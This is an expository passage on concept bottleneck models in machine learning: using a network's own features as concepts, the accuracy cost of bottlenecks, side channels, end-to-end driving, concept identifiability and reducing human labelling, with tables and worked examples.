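De Santis and colleagues used a network's features as the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. A feature from a network trained for the task is more likely to be visible in the data and useful for the decision than a concept suggested by a language model.

The researchers treated each name as "only a hypothesis", so they did not use the features themselves as the bottleneck. Once GPT-4.1 had named a feature, it labelled up to about 1,000 images for that concept. Half of these activated the feature strongly, and the other half did not activate it, though many looked similar to the first half. The researchers then trained a new concept predictor on these labels, so the method still needed paired data even though the features were found without labels. Naming and labelling cost only about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the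 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

The table shows accuracy when an average of five concepts account for at least 95% of a class's score. To make the comparison fair, De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM to look for every concept in every image, instead of only in images of certain classes.

| Model | CUB birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
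| Network's own features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, changed | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

The network's own features were the best of the three bottlenecks everywhere, but still scored three to seven points below the ordinary network. The new predictors learned their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions. But GPT-4.1 also labelled the test images, so these figures show only that its labels are consistent enough to learn, and they could still be consistently wrong. For ordinary moles, GPT-4.1 named some features after skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the mole. There was also leakage, since random words were about as accurate as the real concepts on the bird data when each decision used ten or more concepts.

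A bottleneck with 2,648 concepts is also a lot for anyone to check. The method in *AnyBottle*, which adds one concept at a time, draws its concepts from a large pool of sparse features. It first trains an ordinary classifier, the *teacher*, on the same embeddings. In each round, a program finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, and the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Features that are active there become candidates. If r lists the remaining differences from the teacher across the images, and c lists how active a candidate is in each, the candidate's score for a single output is

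s = |c·r| / |c|.

Suppose the bottleneck falls short of the teacher by 0.9 and 0.8 on two pictures of chainsaws and matches it on two other pictures, so r = (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0). A feature for toothed chains, active only in the first two, has c = (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 1.7/1.41, or 1.2. A feature for outdoor scenes, active in all four, scores 1.7/2, or 0.85. The program therefore adds the toothed-chain feature. In one reported experiment, a feature like this improved chainsaw recognition.

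On five of six image datasets, the bottleneck needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a classifier that used all the active features. It came within two percentage points of the teacher on two datasets and matched or beat it on most of the others. For medical abstracts, 100 features gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for a classifier using 25,893. Skin lesions were harder, and the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own best accuracy, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the easier datasets.

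The final classifier can also stop after the first few concepts when they are enough, because its training randomly cuts off the end of the concept list. It was more than 90% confident about a picture of a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

The program copies the teacher's mistakes because it picks concepts that bring the bottleneck closer to the teacher. If the teacher recognizes polar bears by the snow, "snow" will be a good candidate. A person reading a list of a few dozen concepts might well spot this, which is a reason to keep the list short.

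### Looking for unlisted concepts in clinical data

In medicine, a concept that nobody has listed could be an unknown sign of disease. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests from 41,628 patients. It trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of 14,652 patients at one site, found 4,285 features, and tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan.

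That makes 604,185 combinations, so thousands would pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by luck. Holland and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 8 in 100 million. Even so, 4,463 combinations passed, involving 397 features. Many were familiar, such as a feature for a scarred liver that predicted liver cancer, and one for waste products in the blood that predicted kidney failure and dialysis.

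The researchers compared the features with Phecodes, which are groups of diagnosis codes that experts compiled for research. 69% of the features' associations appeared again in held-out patients at the original site, compared with 49% for the Phecodes. At a second site, the figures were 74% and 64%. The researchers also collected 411 published markers for 21 of the diseases. Adding ten features per disease to these markers raised the average AUROC in held-out patients from 0.749 to 0.774, a modest improvement over a strong baseline.

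Some of these associations may come from a shared cause. Fluid in the abdomen predicted 68 diagnoses, for example, but a scarred liver can cause both the fluid and a later cancer. After Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking and other patient characteristics, along with the most closely related features, 27% of all associations remained, and 54 of the 68 for abdominal fluid disappeared. The diagnoses also came from codes, which have the problems described earlier. A feature for cancer that had spread had 32 associations at the first site, but none held up at the out-of-state site, probably because of differences in coding.

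A search that doesn't start from a list of concepts can also miss ones that doctors consider basic. Protein in the urine is one of the two standard measures for staging chronic kidney disease, but no single feature captured it. A hospital that needed this concept would have to use a probe or a rule instead.

Nearly half of the scan features that predicted disease corresponded to things that radiologists did not consistently mention in their reports. The most striking, labelled I87, was a pattern around the liver and bile ducts. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 93 of those associations appeared again at the second site. It was more common in patients who had had their gallbladder removed, but 52 associations remained after adjusting for that and for liver disease. Holland and colleagues think it may be a sign that medicine has not recognized before. They have not been able to say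 what it is, so a doctor who saw that I87 was active could not check the scan for it.

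## The case against forcing decisions through human concepts

If doctors had required the *Glyph* system to use only concepts they could name, it could not have used I87, the unexplained pattern around the liver that predicted 96 diagnoses. Patients would presumably rather have a correct diagnosis than an explained but wrong one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued more generally in 2017 that one reason to use AI is to find patterns people miss, and that requiring explanations may mean rejecting a better solution because nobody can reduce it to factors people understand. If a version without explanations makes fewer errors overall, they wrote, it may be enough to monitor it and check that its errors do not fall disproportionately on protected groups.

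### When two cases share every listed concept

A concept bottleneck model assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the decision. In symbols,

y ⊥ x | c,

which means that y is independent of x given c. Someone who knew c would learn nothing more about the right decision by looking at the pixels.

Forcing decisions through human concepts can fail when engineers leave out a concept that matters. Suppose a car should brake for a pedestrian if at least two of three things are true: the pedestrian is close to the road, facing it, and walking. Suppose also that the engineers listed only the first two as concepts.

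| Pedestrian | Close | Facing the road | Walking (not listed) | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| B | Yes | No | No | Carry on |

The task predictor receives c = (1, 0) for both pedestrians, so it makes the same decision for both and gets one wrong. If all eight combinations of the three facts are equally common, "close" and "facing" agree in four of them, which settles the decision. In the other four, the decision depends on "walking", which the task predictor does not receive, so it is right only half the time. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%, however many labels the engineers collect for the two listed concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) uses a test task with the same structure.

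Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a score for how complete a set of concepts is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Half of the eight combinations call for braking, so the decision starts with one bit of uncertainty. The two listed concepts remove all of that uncertainty half the time and none of it otherwise, so they remove 0.5 bits on average. The camera footage also shows whether the pedestrian is walking, so it removes the whole bit. C is therefore 0.5/1 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a complete set of concepts.

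The engineers could add "walking" to the list only if they thought of it and could pay for the labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to predict every concept a future task will need.

### The cost in accuracy

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of forcing decisions through human concepts by comparing an ordinary network with two kinds of bottleneck on three image collections. *Hard* bottlenecks pass only yes-or-no concepts to the task predictor, while *soft* ones pass probabilities or richer representations.

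| Dataset | Ordinary network | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. The hard models predicted the concepts with 98% accuracy but identified the right class at most 10% of the time. Better concept detection would hardly have helped, since a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12%. The soft models reached over 70%, so they must have relied mostly on leakage, which is information beyond what the concepts mean.

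PartImageNet is an extreme case, and Alshami and colleagues treat it as a stress test. On the birds, the hard models lost almost no accuracy, partly because the 112 attributes describe the species so fully, and perhaps also because the ordinary network was not very good. In 2020, a stronger ordinary network beat the strictest bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues by more than six points. With only 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found a much larger loss. A strict bottleneck reached 47.6%, compared with 73.3% for a model that could also use unnamed information.

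Some of the lost accuracy can come from how a model predicts its concepts. Most bottlenecks predict each concept separately, so they can give a substantial probability to an animal having both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. Without adding any concepts, this raised a hard model's accuracy on birds from 79.5% to 81.7%, close to the best soft model's 82.7%.

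The loss of accuracy can also disappear when people already make the decision from the concepts. Havasi and colleagues tested this on a hospital warning score that adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severely low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. Their improved hard model was 48.5% accurate, slightly better than any soft model. There was no loss on the knee grades in the 2020 study either. The bottleneck in *AnyBottle* beat its unconstrained teacher on flower photographs, but it used a network's own features, and a list of concepts that people write in advance may not do as well.

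### Two vectors for each concept

One response is to keep the named concepts but let each carry more than a single number. In the design of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept from the input. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring function reads both and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion,

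ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻,

and passes the mixed vectors for all the concepts to the task predictor.

Suppose for pedestrian A and the concept "facing the road", c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (0.2, −0.8). If a person sees from the footage that the pedestrian is facing the road, they can set p to 1, and the task predictor receives (2, 1) instead. During training, a program makes such corrections at random for a quarter of the concepts, so the task predictor learns to respond to them.

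The vectors differ from one input to the next. Pedestrian B might have the same c⁺ and p as pedestrian A but c⁻ = (0, 3), which gives a mixture of (0.2, 2.8), so the task predictor can brake for A and carry on for B. Someone shown only the concept probabilities sees the same values for both and cannot tell why the decisions differ.

The extra information can make a model considerably more accurate. On photographs of celebrities, with 256 classes and only six concepts, the model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Correcting its concepts improved its accuracy further. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the "wrong" vector still carrying information about the class. This tolerance protects against human mistakes, but it also confirms that the decision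 depends on more than whether the named concept is present.

### Side channels

A *side channel* keeps the extra information apart from the concepts. The decision becomes

ŷ = f(ĉ, r),

where r is a list of values that the network computes from the input and nobody has named. Havasi and colleagues gave their bird model 100 such values and trained it with only some of the concepts. It became about as accurate as a soft bottleneck, and correcting its concepts still worked. Users can also switch the side channel off. A small network then estimates from the concepts alone what the unnamed values would be, so the concepts fully determine the decision, usually at some cost in accuracy.

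Switching off a side channel also shows how much a model depends on it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures the share of decisions that stay the same, so if 300 out of 1,000 decisions change, the score is 0.7. The paper also counts the vectors in concept embedding models as side channels. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts were sufficient.

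Training can discourage a model from relying on its side channel. Debot and Marra added a penalty for decisions that change when the side channel is turned off. In a model that judged whether a face was young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. But on the digit task, models with a linear task predictor were accurate only when they depended entirely on the side channel, and were very inaccurate without it. The concepts contained enough information for the task, but a weighted sum was too simple to combine them correctly.

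*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model with a side channel that is randomly switched off during training. The model's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. This is useful for a hospital with few labels, but it also means that the hospital would not be able to tell from good accuracy whether important concepts were missing from the list.

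Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck with the same incomplete list of concepts explains no more and makes more mistakes. The more accurate bird model had 500 unnamed values beside its 22 concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the strict model's top five. Without special training to make the model respond to corrections, the overlap was only 2.0. So with that training, the model appears to use the concepts much as the strict one does, but about 26 points of its accuracy depend on something else.

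This seems a good trade for a bird guide, but it is a worse one for an auditor who wants to know whether gender affected a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems can easily reconstruct sensitive characteristics from detailed data. A side channel could carry a proxy for gender without anyone seeing it.

### End-to-end driving

Traditional self-driving systems combine AI with detailed maps and hand-written rules for different situations. An *end-to-end* system, which goes straight from sensor data to driving decisions, can learn from recordings of human drivers. The drivers' actions serve as the training targets, so nobody has to label every pedestrian and kerb first.

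The London company Wayve builds systems of this kind. *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), IT之家's summary of a Reuters report, presents the company's arguments. Wayve's engineers say that nobody can foresee every rare situation and write a rule for it, and that relying too heavily on rules can make a car less adaptable. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company can enter new markets faster because it doesn't need to map local roads or write code for local conditions. The system has driven in hundreds of cities without that preparation. This is good evidence that it can drive without local maps, but not that it drives more safely than a system with hand-defined concepts would.

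End-to-end driving models now also take little computing power to train. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes one that uses only cameras and trains in less than a day on a single machine with eight processors. In simulation, it did better than two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the first of which learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving data. KE:SAI also had to deal with known weaknesses of learning from recordings. One is the copycat problem, in which a network learns to repeat the car's recent behaviour because human drivers usually keep doing what they were doing. Such a network can predict recorded driving well without having learned when to brake.

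Developers have not dropped human concepts altogether:

- *Display.* European law requires new cars to show the driver the current speed limit, so even an end-to-end car needs some way to get it, such as reading signs.
- *Checking.* NVIDIA's in-car design runs a traditional system beside the newer one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry conference. Each proposes a path, and a further layer of software chooses between them.
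- *Explanation.* The same report describes Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, which can state in words what it has recognized and why it chose an action. Motional and MIT have also built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time, as Daws (2026) reports in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*.

A stated reason is useful to engineers only if it matches what determined the car's path, and a fluent sentence doesn't prove that it does. Concepts can also help in training without constraining the decision. The most accurate bird model in the 2020 study used them this way, and driving networks can do the same with object labels.

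End-to-end driving is now a commercial product. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's system into production cars within two years, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* describes Wayve's own taxi service and a small launch of driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, by Tesla, which moved to end-to-end models several years ago.

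### Testing outcomes instead of explaining decisions

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, defends its approach mainly by pointing to results. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer in the cities it serves. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call such support empirical evidence and discuss it as an alternative to explanation. Such evidence might show, for example, that an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots, or that a diagnostic tool reduces deaths. Some kinds of discrimination are visible only in aggregate, so outcome testing can find problems that explanations of individual decisions would miss.

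Judging a system by its outcomes works best when people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can accept waiting for some to happen. Suppose a fault causes one crash per 10 million miles on average. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash. Waymo has driven far enough to find faults this rare, but a new company has not, and a major software update makes the old miles less informative.

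Outcome testing still requires concept labels. To check whether a car detects children as reliably as adults, someone has to record which pedestrians in the test were children. Doshi-Velez and colleagues similarly point out that auditors must measure protected characteristics to test for discrimination. But testing requires far fewer labels than training, and the system can remain free to make decisions without using human concepts.

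Their other alternative is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system has a certain property. People trust encryption because of such proofs, and a lottery can be provably fair even though nobody can explain why a particular ticket won. But a proof covers only what people can specify formally. Engineers might prove that a car never exceeds the speed limit stored in its computer. To prove that the stored limit is correct, they would need a formal definition of which pixels make up a speed limit sign. Nobody has one, which is why engineers train these systems on labelled photographs.

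Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars crashes half as often as human drivers, and one of its cars hits a cyclist. Neither the fleet's record nor a proof that the car obeyed its stored speed limit can establish whether the car failed to detect the cyclist, classified the cyclist as a signpost, or detected the cyclist but miscalculated the distance. Under strict liability, the cyclist might get compensation without anyone knowing the cause, but the engineers would still need to know it to decide what to repair.

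## How many human labels are needed

To find out whether the car detected the cyclist, engineers need a way to read "cyclist" from the car's data, which usually takes labelled examples. The number of examples varies widely between studies. Koh and colleagues had concept labels for all 21,340 of their training X-rays, Kim and colleagues located a concept with 30 pictures, and Oikarinen and colleagues used no human concept labels. Whether fewer labels are enough depends on what other information links the network's outputs to the concept.

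### Why correct decisions do not fix the concepts

Decisions are often easier to record than concepts. A hospital's records include which patients later developed cancer, so nobody has to review a chart to find out. A network that learned the right concepts from such outcomes alone would save labelling work.

A hall light with two switches shows why it may not. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a network has to predict from photographs of both switches whether the light is on. The concepts c₁ and c₂ are 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and the decision is their exclusive-or, y = c₁ ⊕ c₂, which is 1 when they differ. The table shows three sets of concepts the network could learn.

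| Switches | Light | Right concepts | Both inverted | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | Off | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down, up | On | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Up, down | On | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Up, up | Off | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three predict the light perfectly. In the collapsed version, the first number is the answer and the second is always 0. In each of the four rows, two pairs of values give the right answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 solutions. No number of photographs labelled only "on" or "off" can rule out any of them.

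Inverting both concepts does little harm, because one labelled photograph reveals the mistake and renaming the outputs fixes it. The collapsed version cannot distinguish "both up" from "both down", and renaming its outputs cannot restore the difference. Only four of the 16 solutions have the right concepts or would have them after renaming. The other 12 get the training decisions right with the wrong concepts, which *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls a shortcut.

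There are far more shortcuts when the network also has to learn the rule that connects the concepts to the decision. In a task where the network judges whether two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the network is given the rule and about 100,000 when it has to learn it.

The number of shortcuts also depends on how much the decision reveals about the concepts. The researchers trained a bottleneck on pairs of handwritten digits without concept labels. When it had to predict the sum, it recognized the individual digits with an F1 of 0.99. When it only had to predict whether the sum was odd, its F1 was still 0.90 on the decision but 0.09 on the digits. A network can tell whether the sum is odd while treating all odd digits as the same, but it can't predict the sum that way. If it applies the same digit reader to both pictures and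 adds the results, it has to read a seven as 7 for a pair of sevens to add up to 14.

They also proved that training on decisions alone can be enough. If no shortcut fits the training data, any bottleneck that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts, up to renaming. This result assumes that the input always determines the concepts, that the concepts fully determine the decision, and that the task predictor gains nothing by hedging between concepts.

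Extra information can remove shortcuts. In the switch example, labelling a "both up" photograph eliminates half of the 16 solutions, and one label for each of the four positions leaves only the right one. Adding a second decision based on the same concepts, such as a fan that runs only when both switches are up, cuts the 16 solutions to four. Without the fan, applying the same reader to each switch cuts the 16 to two, the right solution and its inversion, so a single label is then enough.

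However, this argument holds only if the network treats all photographs of "both up" alike. A real network has to recognize the position in dim light and on unfamiliar switches, which can take many more labels.

For the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues tried three remedies that don't use concept labels: training the network to reconstruct its input, to use its concepts about equally often, and to give altered copies of an image the same concepts. None of these improved the match between the network's concepts and the real digits, although the last kept the network from merging different digits. Concept labels did improve the match.

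Even a full set of concept labels may not teach the network the right rule. In one test, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. Without concept labels, the network's F1 score on these missing pairs was 0.01. Labelling every digit raised it to 0.40, and it reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the task predictor directly on the true digits. A network that subtracts instead of adding can fit all the training pairs, so the training examples have to cover the combinations that matter.

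### When unlabelled data can be enough

Researchers who look for concepts in raw data without any labels, not even for decisions, have a similar problem. Suppose images vary in two independent ways, size c₁ and brightness c₂, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures,

a = (c₁ + c₂)/√2, b = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

These are also independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and a program can compute the same images from a and b as from size and brightness. So you can't tell from any collection of images, however large, which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that there are infinitely many ways to remix any set of independent factors so that every new factor depends on all the old ones while the data look exactly the same. An unsupervised method can therefore separate the factors only with assumptions about the data or the model.

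*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) mentions two assumptions that do make this possible, sparsity and access to several environments. The example shows why each can help.

- *Sparsity.* Suppose only one of size and brightness differs from its average in each image. Then one of c₁ and c₂ is always 0, whereas a and b are both nonzero. A method that looks for the description with the most zeros will choose size and brightness.
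- *Several environments.* Suppose size varies more at a second site, with a variance of 4. Size and brightness are still independent there, but a and b now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A method that looks for factors that are independent at both sites can rule out the mixtures.

Debole and colleagues warn that such conditions may not hold at scale. Even if they do, the factors, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, have no names. In the best case, labels are needed only to name a concept that the method has already isolated, and a handful may be enough.

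### How closely machine labels match human ones

The other way to save human labelling is to get labels from a pretrained model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tested this on three image collections that already had reference labels for every concept. One contains computer-generated scenes of a single object in a room, with concepts such as "azure wall". The other two contain photographs, one of celebrities and one of the CUB birds. The table shows the average precision and recall of three labellers: CLIP; Grounding DINO, a detector; and LLaVA, a small language model that answers questions about images.

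| Labeller | Computer-generated scenes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Grounding DINO could nearly have replaced human labellers on the bird images, but when it reported a concept in the computer-generated scenes, it was usually wrong. The researchers suspect that these scenes look too unlike the models' pretraining images, and doubt that the models have trouble with colours and shapes as such.

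The bird figures may overstate Grounding DINO's performance. The reference labels for CUB are the same for every bird of a species, so if the program used the class-based concept lists described earlier, those lists would have ruled out most false positives before the detector processed the photograph.

All three labellers are small or old by current standards, and the researchers left out larger ones because of the computing power they need. A newer method in *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* predicts concepts accurately on synthetic and real images, but only after supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that vision-language models can learn such concepts, but not that they can do so without labelled examples.

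An engineer who checks only a system's decisions can easily miss poor labels, because the decisions can still be good. In Debole and colleagues' tests, a label-free bottleneck detected a red pill-shaped object in the computer-generated scenes with an F1 of 0.96, but its average AUROC on the concepts was only 0.72. On birds, its AUROC on the concepts was 0.45, worse than guessing, yet its F1 on the species was 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a bottleneck with full human labels.

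### Spreading a few hundred labels

Debole and colleagues combined the two sources. Pretrained models may mislabel individual images, but their embeddings tend to put similar images close together, so a human label on one image is evidence about its neighbours. The researchers used a *Gaussian process* to spread the labels this way. It treats a concept as a score that varies smoothly across embedding space. The closeness of two embeddings z and z′ is

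K(z, z′) = α² exp(−|z − z′|² / 2ρ²),

which is largest when they coincide and fades with distance, more slowly if ρ is large. The expected score of a new image is a weighted sum over the n labelled ones,

s(z) = w₁K(z, z₁) + … + wₙK(z, zₙ),

where the weights make the scores of the labelled images match their labels.

Suppose α and ρ are both 1. Two labelled photographs, one of a striped bird (+1) and one of a plain bird (−1), are a distance of 3 apart. They barely affect each other, so their weights are close to 1 and −1. A new photograph lies between them, at a distance of 1 from the striped bird and 2 from the plain one. Its closeness is 0.61 to the striped bird and 0.14 to the plain one, so its score is about 0.61 − 0.14 = 0.47, which leans towards "striped".

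The process also estimates the uncertainty of each score. The variance is 1 where there are no labels nearby, and here it falls to about 1 − 0.61² − 0.14² = 0.61. For a photograph far from both birds, the score would be close to 0 and the variance close to 1, so a user could see that the labels give almost no information about it. A linear probe does not provide this estimate, and its scores can become more extreme with distance from the labelled examples.

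The researchers tested this on the three collections above and on photographs of skin lesions, where an expert had recorded one of seven lesion types for each photograph. They drew 340 images at random from each training set and used all the concept labels for those images. They then trained a linear task predictor on every training image, since the decisions were already recorded. They used embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels or captions (not the same network as Grounding DINO).

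The table shows how well each method predicted the concepts, measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". A method that always answered "absent" would score roughly 0.45 on all four datasets.

| Training labels | Scenes | Celebrities | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only, best of three methods | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 340 images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
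| 340 images, Gaussian process on CLIP | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 340 images, Gaussian process on DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| All images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The 340 images were 0.7% of the training set for the scenes, 1.4% for the celebrities, 4.8% for the skin lesions and 7% for the birds. With a Gaussian process, their human labels beat machine labels in every case. The improvement was small for CLIP on birds, where machine labels were already good, and large on skin lesions, where machine labels were no better than always answering "absent".

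On skin lesions and birds, the process on DINOv3 beat the bottleneck with all the labels. Much of the difference may come from the embeddings, because the ordinary bottleneck used ResNet-18, a smaller and older network. The result therefore doesn't show that 340 labelled images are better than thousands.

Linear probes on the same embeddings are a fairer comparison. On birds, a probe on CLIP trained with every label scored about three percentage points higher than the Gaussian process did with a limited number of labels. When both methods had the same 340 random images, the Gaussian process scored higher in four of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding, and the two were close in the rest. So a few hundred human labels seem to help a lot when the embedding is good, and a simple probe often gets most of that benefit.

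The Gaussian process had a clearer advantage in calibration. In a well-calibrated model, concepts with a predicted probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time. Its calibration error on birds was 0.02, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.23 for a probe on CLIP and 0.32 for the fully labelled bottleneck. A radiologist deciding which predicted findings to check would benefit from better calibration even if the average accuracy were the same.

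Good estimates of uncertainty should also help in choosing what to label next, an approach known as *active learning*. For the celebrities, Debole and colleagues drew 95 new images in each round, with 3,705 concepts to label in total, and labelled the 2,340 most uncertain, as many as in 60 fully labelled images. The final scores were mixed, although the researchers present the method as an improvement. Compared with labelling random images in full, it raised the concept F1 by one to three points with CLIP, but with DINOv3 it made no difference on birds and lowered the F1 by two to four points elsewhere.

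Labelling one image can also take many judgements. For skin lesions, 340 images need 340 judgements, because each image has one lesion type. For birds, the same number of images needs 38,080, because each has 112 attributes. This is far fewer than the roughly 540,000 needed for the whole training set, but it would still be a lot to ask of a specialist.

### Copying labels from similar images

In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues spread labels in a simpler way. For each image without concept labels, a program finds the most similar labelled images and averages their labels, giving closer images more weight. Suppose the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first two show a striped tail. The weights are the reciprocals of the distances, 10, 5 and 2.5, so the unlabelled image gets a striped-tail label of 15/17.5, or 0.86.

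A network trained on these copied labels often based a concept on an irrelevant part of the image. A second step therefore compares each concept with every region of the image, computes another label from the average match, and penalizes the network when the two labels disagree. With concept labels for 10% of the data, accuracy across four datasets averaged 2.44% lower for concepts and 3.93% lower for the task than the best fully labelled method.

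These results are encouraging, but a model can have high accuracy and still miss cases of rare concepts. The images without concept labels also had decision labels. In a collection like CUB, where the species determines every concept label, concept labels for one photograph per species would in principle be enough to fill in the rest. Decision labels would help much less with X-rays, because those with the same arthritis grade can show different findings.

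Copying labels also spreads mistakes. Park, Mun and colleagues found that even moderate errors in concept labels make a bottleneck less accurate, harder to interpret and less responsive to corrections. A small group of vulnerable concepts accounted for most of the loss in performance. If engineers can identify that group, they could concentrate expert labelling on those concepts and use copied or machine labels for the rest.

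### Choosing which patients to label

Patient records often already contain an easily obtained label, but it may be wrong. *RELEAP* (Yang, Pollak and colleagues, 2026) studied smoking, an important predictor of lung cancer. At Duke University's health system, about 30% of patients had reported a history of smoking, but only about 10% had a diagnosis code for it. The codes therefore missed at least two thirds of the patients who had reported smoking.

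Their program starts with the codes and corrects the labels of a few patients at a time. It scores each remaining patient on how uncertain the current model is about their cancer risk, how different they are from the patients already labelled, and how much seven versions of a model, each trained on a different sample, disagree about them. It measures uncertainty with entropy, as in the earlier check on concept scores. With two outcomes, the entropy is 0.69 for a predicted risk of 50% and 0.20 for one of 95%. The program then takes a weighted sum of the three scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 give a total of 0.63. The patients with the highest totals get corrected labels, and the program retrains the cancer model. If the predictions improve, reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards the combination that worked.

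Correcting the labels this way raised the AUROC for predicting lung cancer from 0.774 to 0.807, nearly as high as when everyone's labels were corrected. Learning the weights may not have been necessary, since fixed strategies such as always choosing the most uncertain patients did about as well in simulations. The choice of patients mattered most when only 1% had the outcome, and the strategies gave similar results at 10% and 30%.

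The "correct" labels came from patients' own reports and a language model's reading of their notes, not from chart review. They already existed for all patients, and the program revealed them as needed. The study is therefore evidence about how to choose which patients to label when labels are limited, not about how many charts clinicians would have to read. Because the program looks for labels that improve cancer predictions, it may also leave mistakes that don't affect those predictions. A hospital that wanted to use "smoker" for another purpose, such as planning anaesthesia, might need to correct the labels of different patients.

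### Expert concepts that captions leave out

Many of the concepts in these image experiments, such as hair colour or a striped tail, are things people mention in captions. The skin lesion images come closest to testing expert concepts, and there a few hundred expert labels helped where machine labels failed. However, each of those images has exactly one of seven diagnoses, whereas findings like bone spurs can occur in any combination and may be much less conspicuous. DINOv3's strong performance is promising because it learned without captions. An embedding may therefore contain a concept that captions never mention, in which case people only have to label enough examples to locate it.

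A convincing study would start with findings that specialists can judge but captions rarely mention, and confirm that vision-language models cannot detect these findings from a description. Researchers would then train the same kinds of probe on the same embeddings with 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and more positive examples. They would test the probes on images that several specialists had labelled independently, and compare the results with how well the specialists agreed.

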